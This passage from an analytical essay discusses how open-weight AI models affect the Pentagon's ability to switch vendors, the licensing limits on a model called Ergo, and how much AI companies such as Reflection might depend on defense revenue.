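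With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could hire another company to support the same weights, which it can't do with a closed lab. To switch companies, it would have to own the tuned weights, the training data and the tests, and keep some staff who understood them. Ergo's license makes switching harder. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Amazon before it can offer Ergo as a service, according to The Rundown AI. Palantir would therefore probably need Amazon's permission to host Ergo for the military.

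Reflection also looks more likely than OpenAI or Anthropic to depend on defense money. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends about $150 million a month renting computers from SpaceX, and forecasts its annualized revenue at only $60 million at the end of 2027, with wide uncertainty. If Reflection earned that much from other customers and $100 million a year from the Pentagon, defense would provide more than 60 percent of its revenue, close to Lockheed's share. Dubach's forecast may therefore fit a startup selling support for open models better than the frontier labs.

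Open models could also make the closed labs more dependent on the Pentagon. Bego suggests that a fall in AI company valuations could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. If civilian customers made that switch, defense would become a larger share of the labs' revenue. But the Pentagon could use the same cheap models, so it would have less need for the labs.
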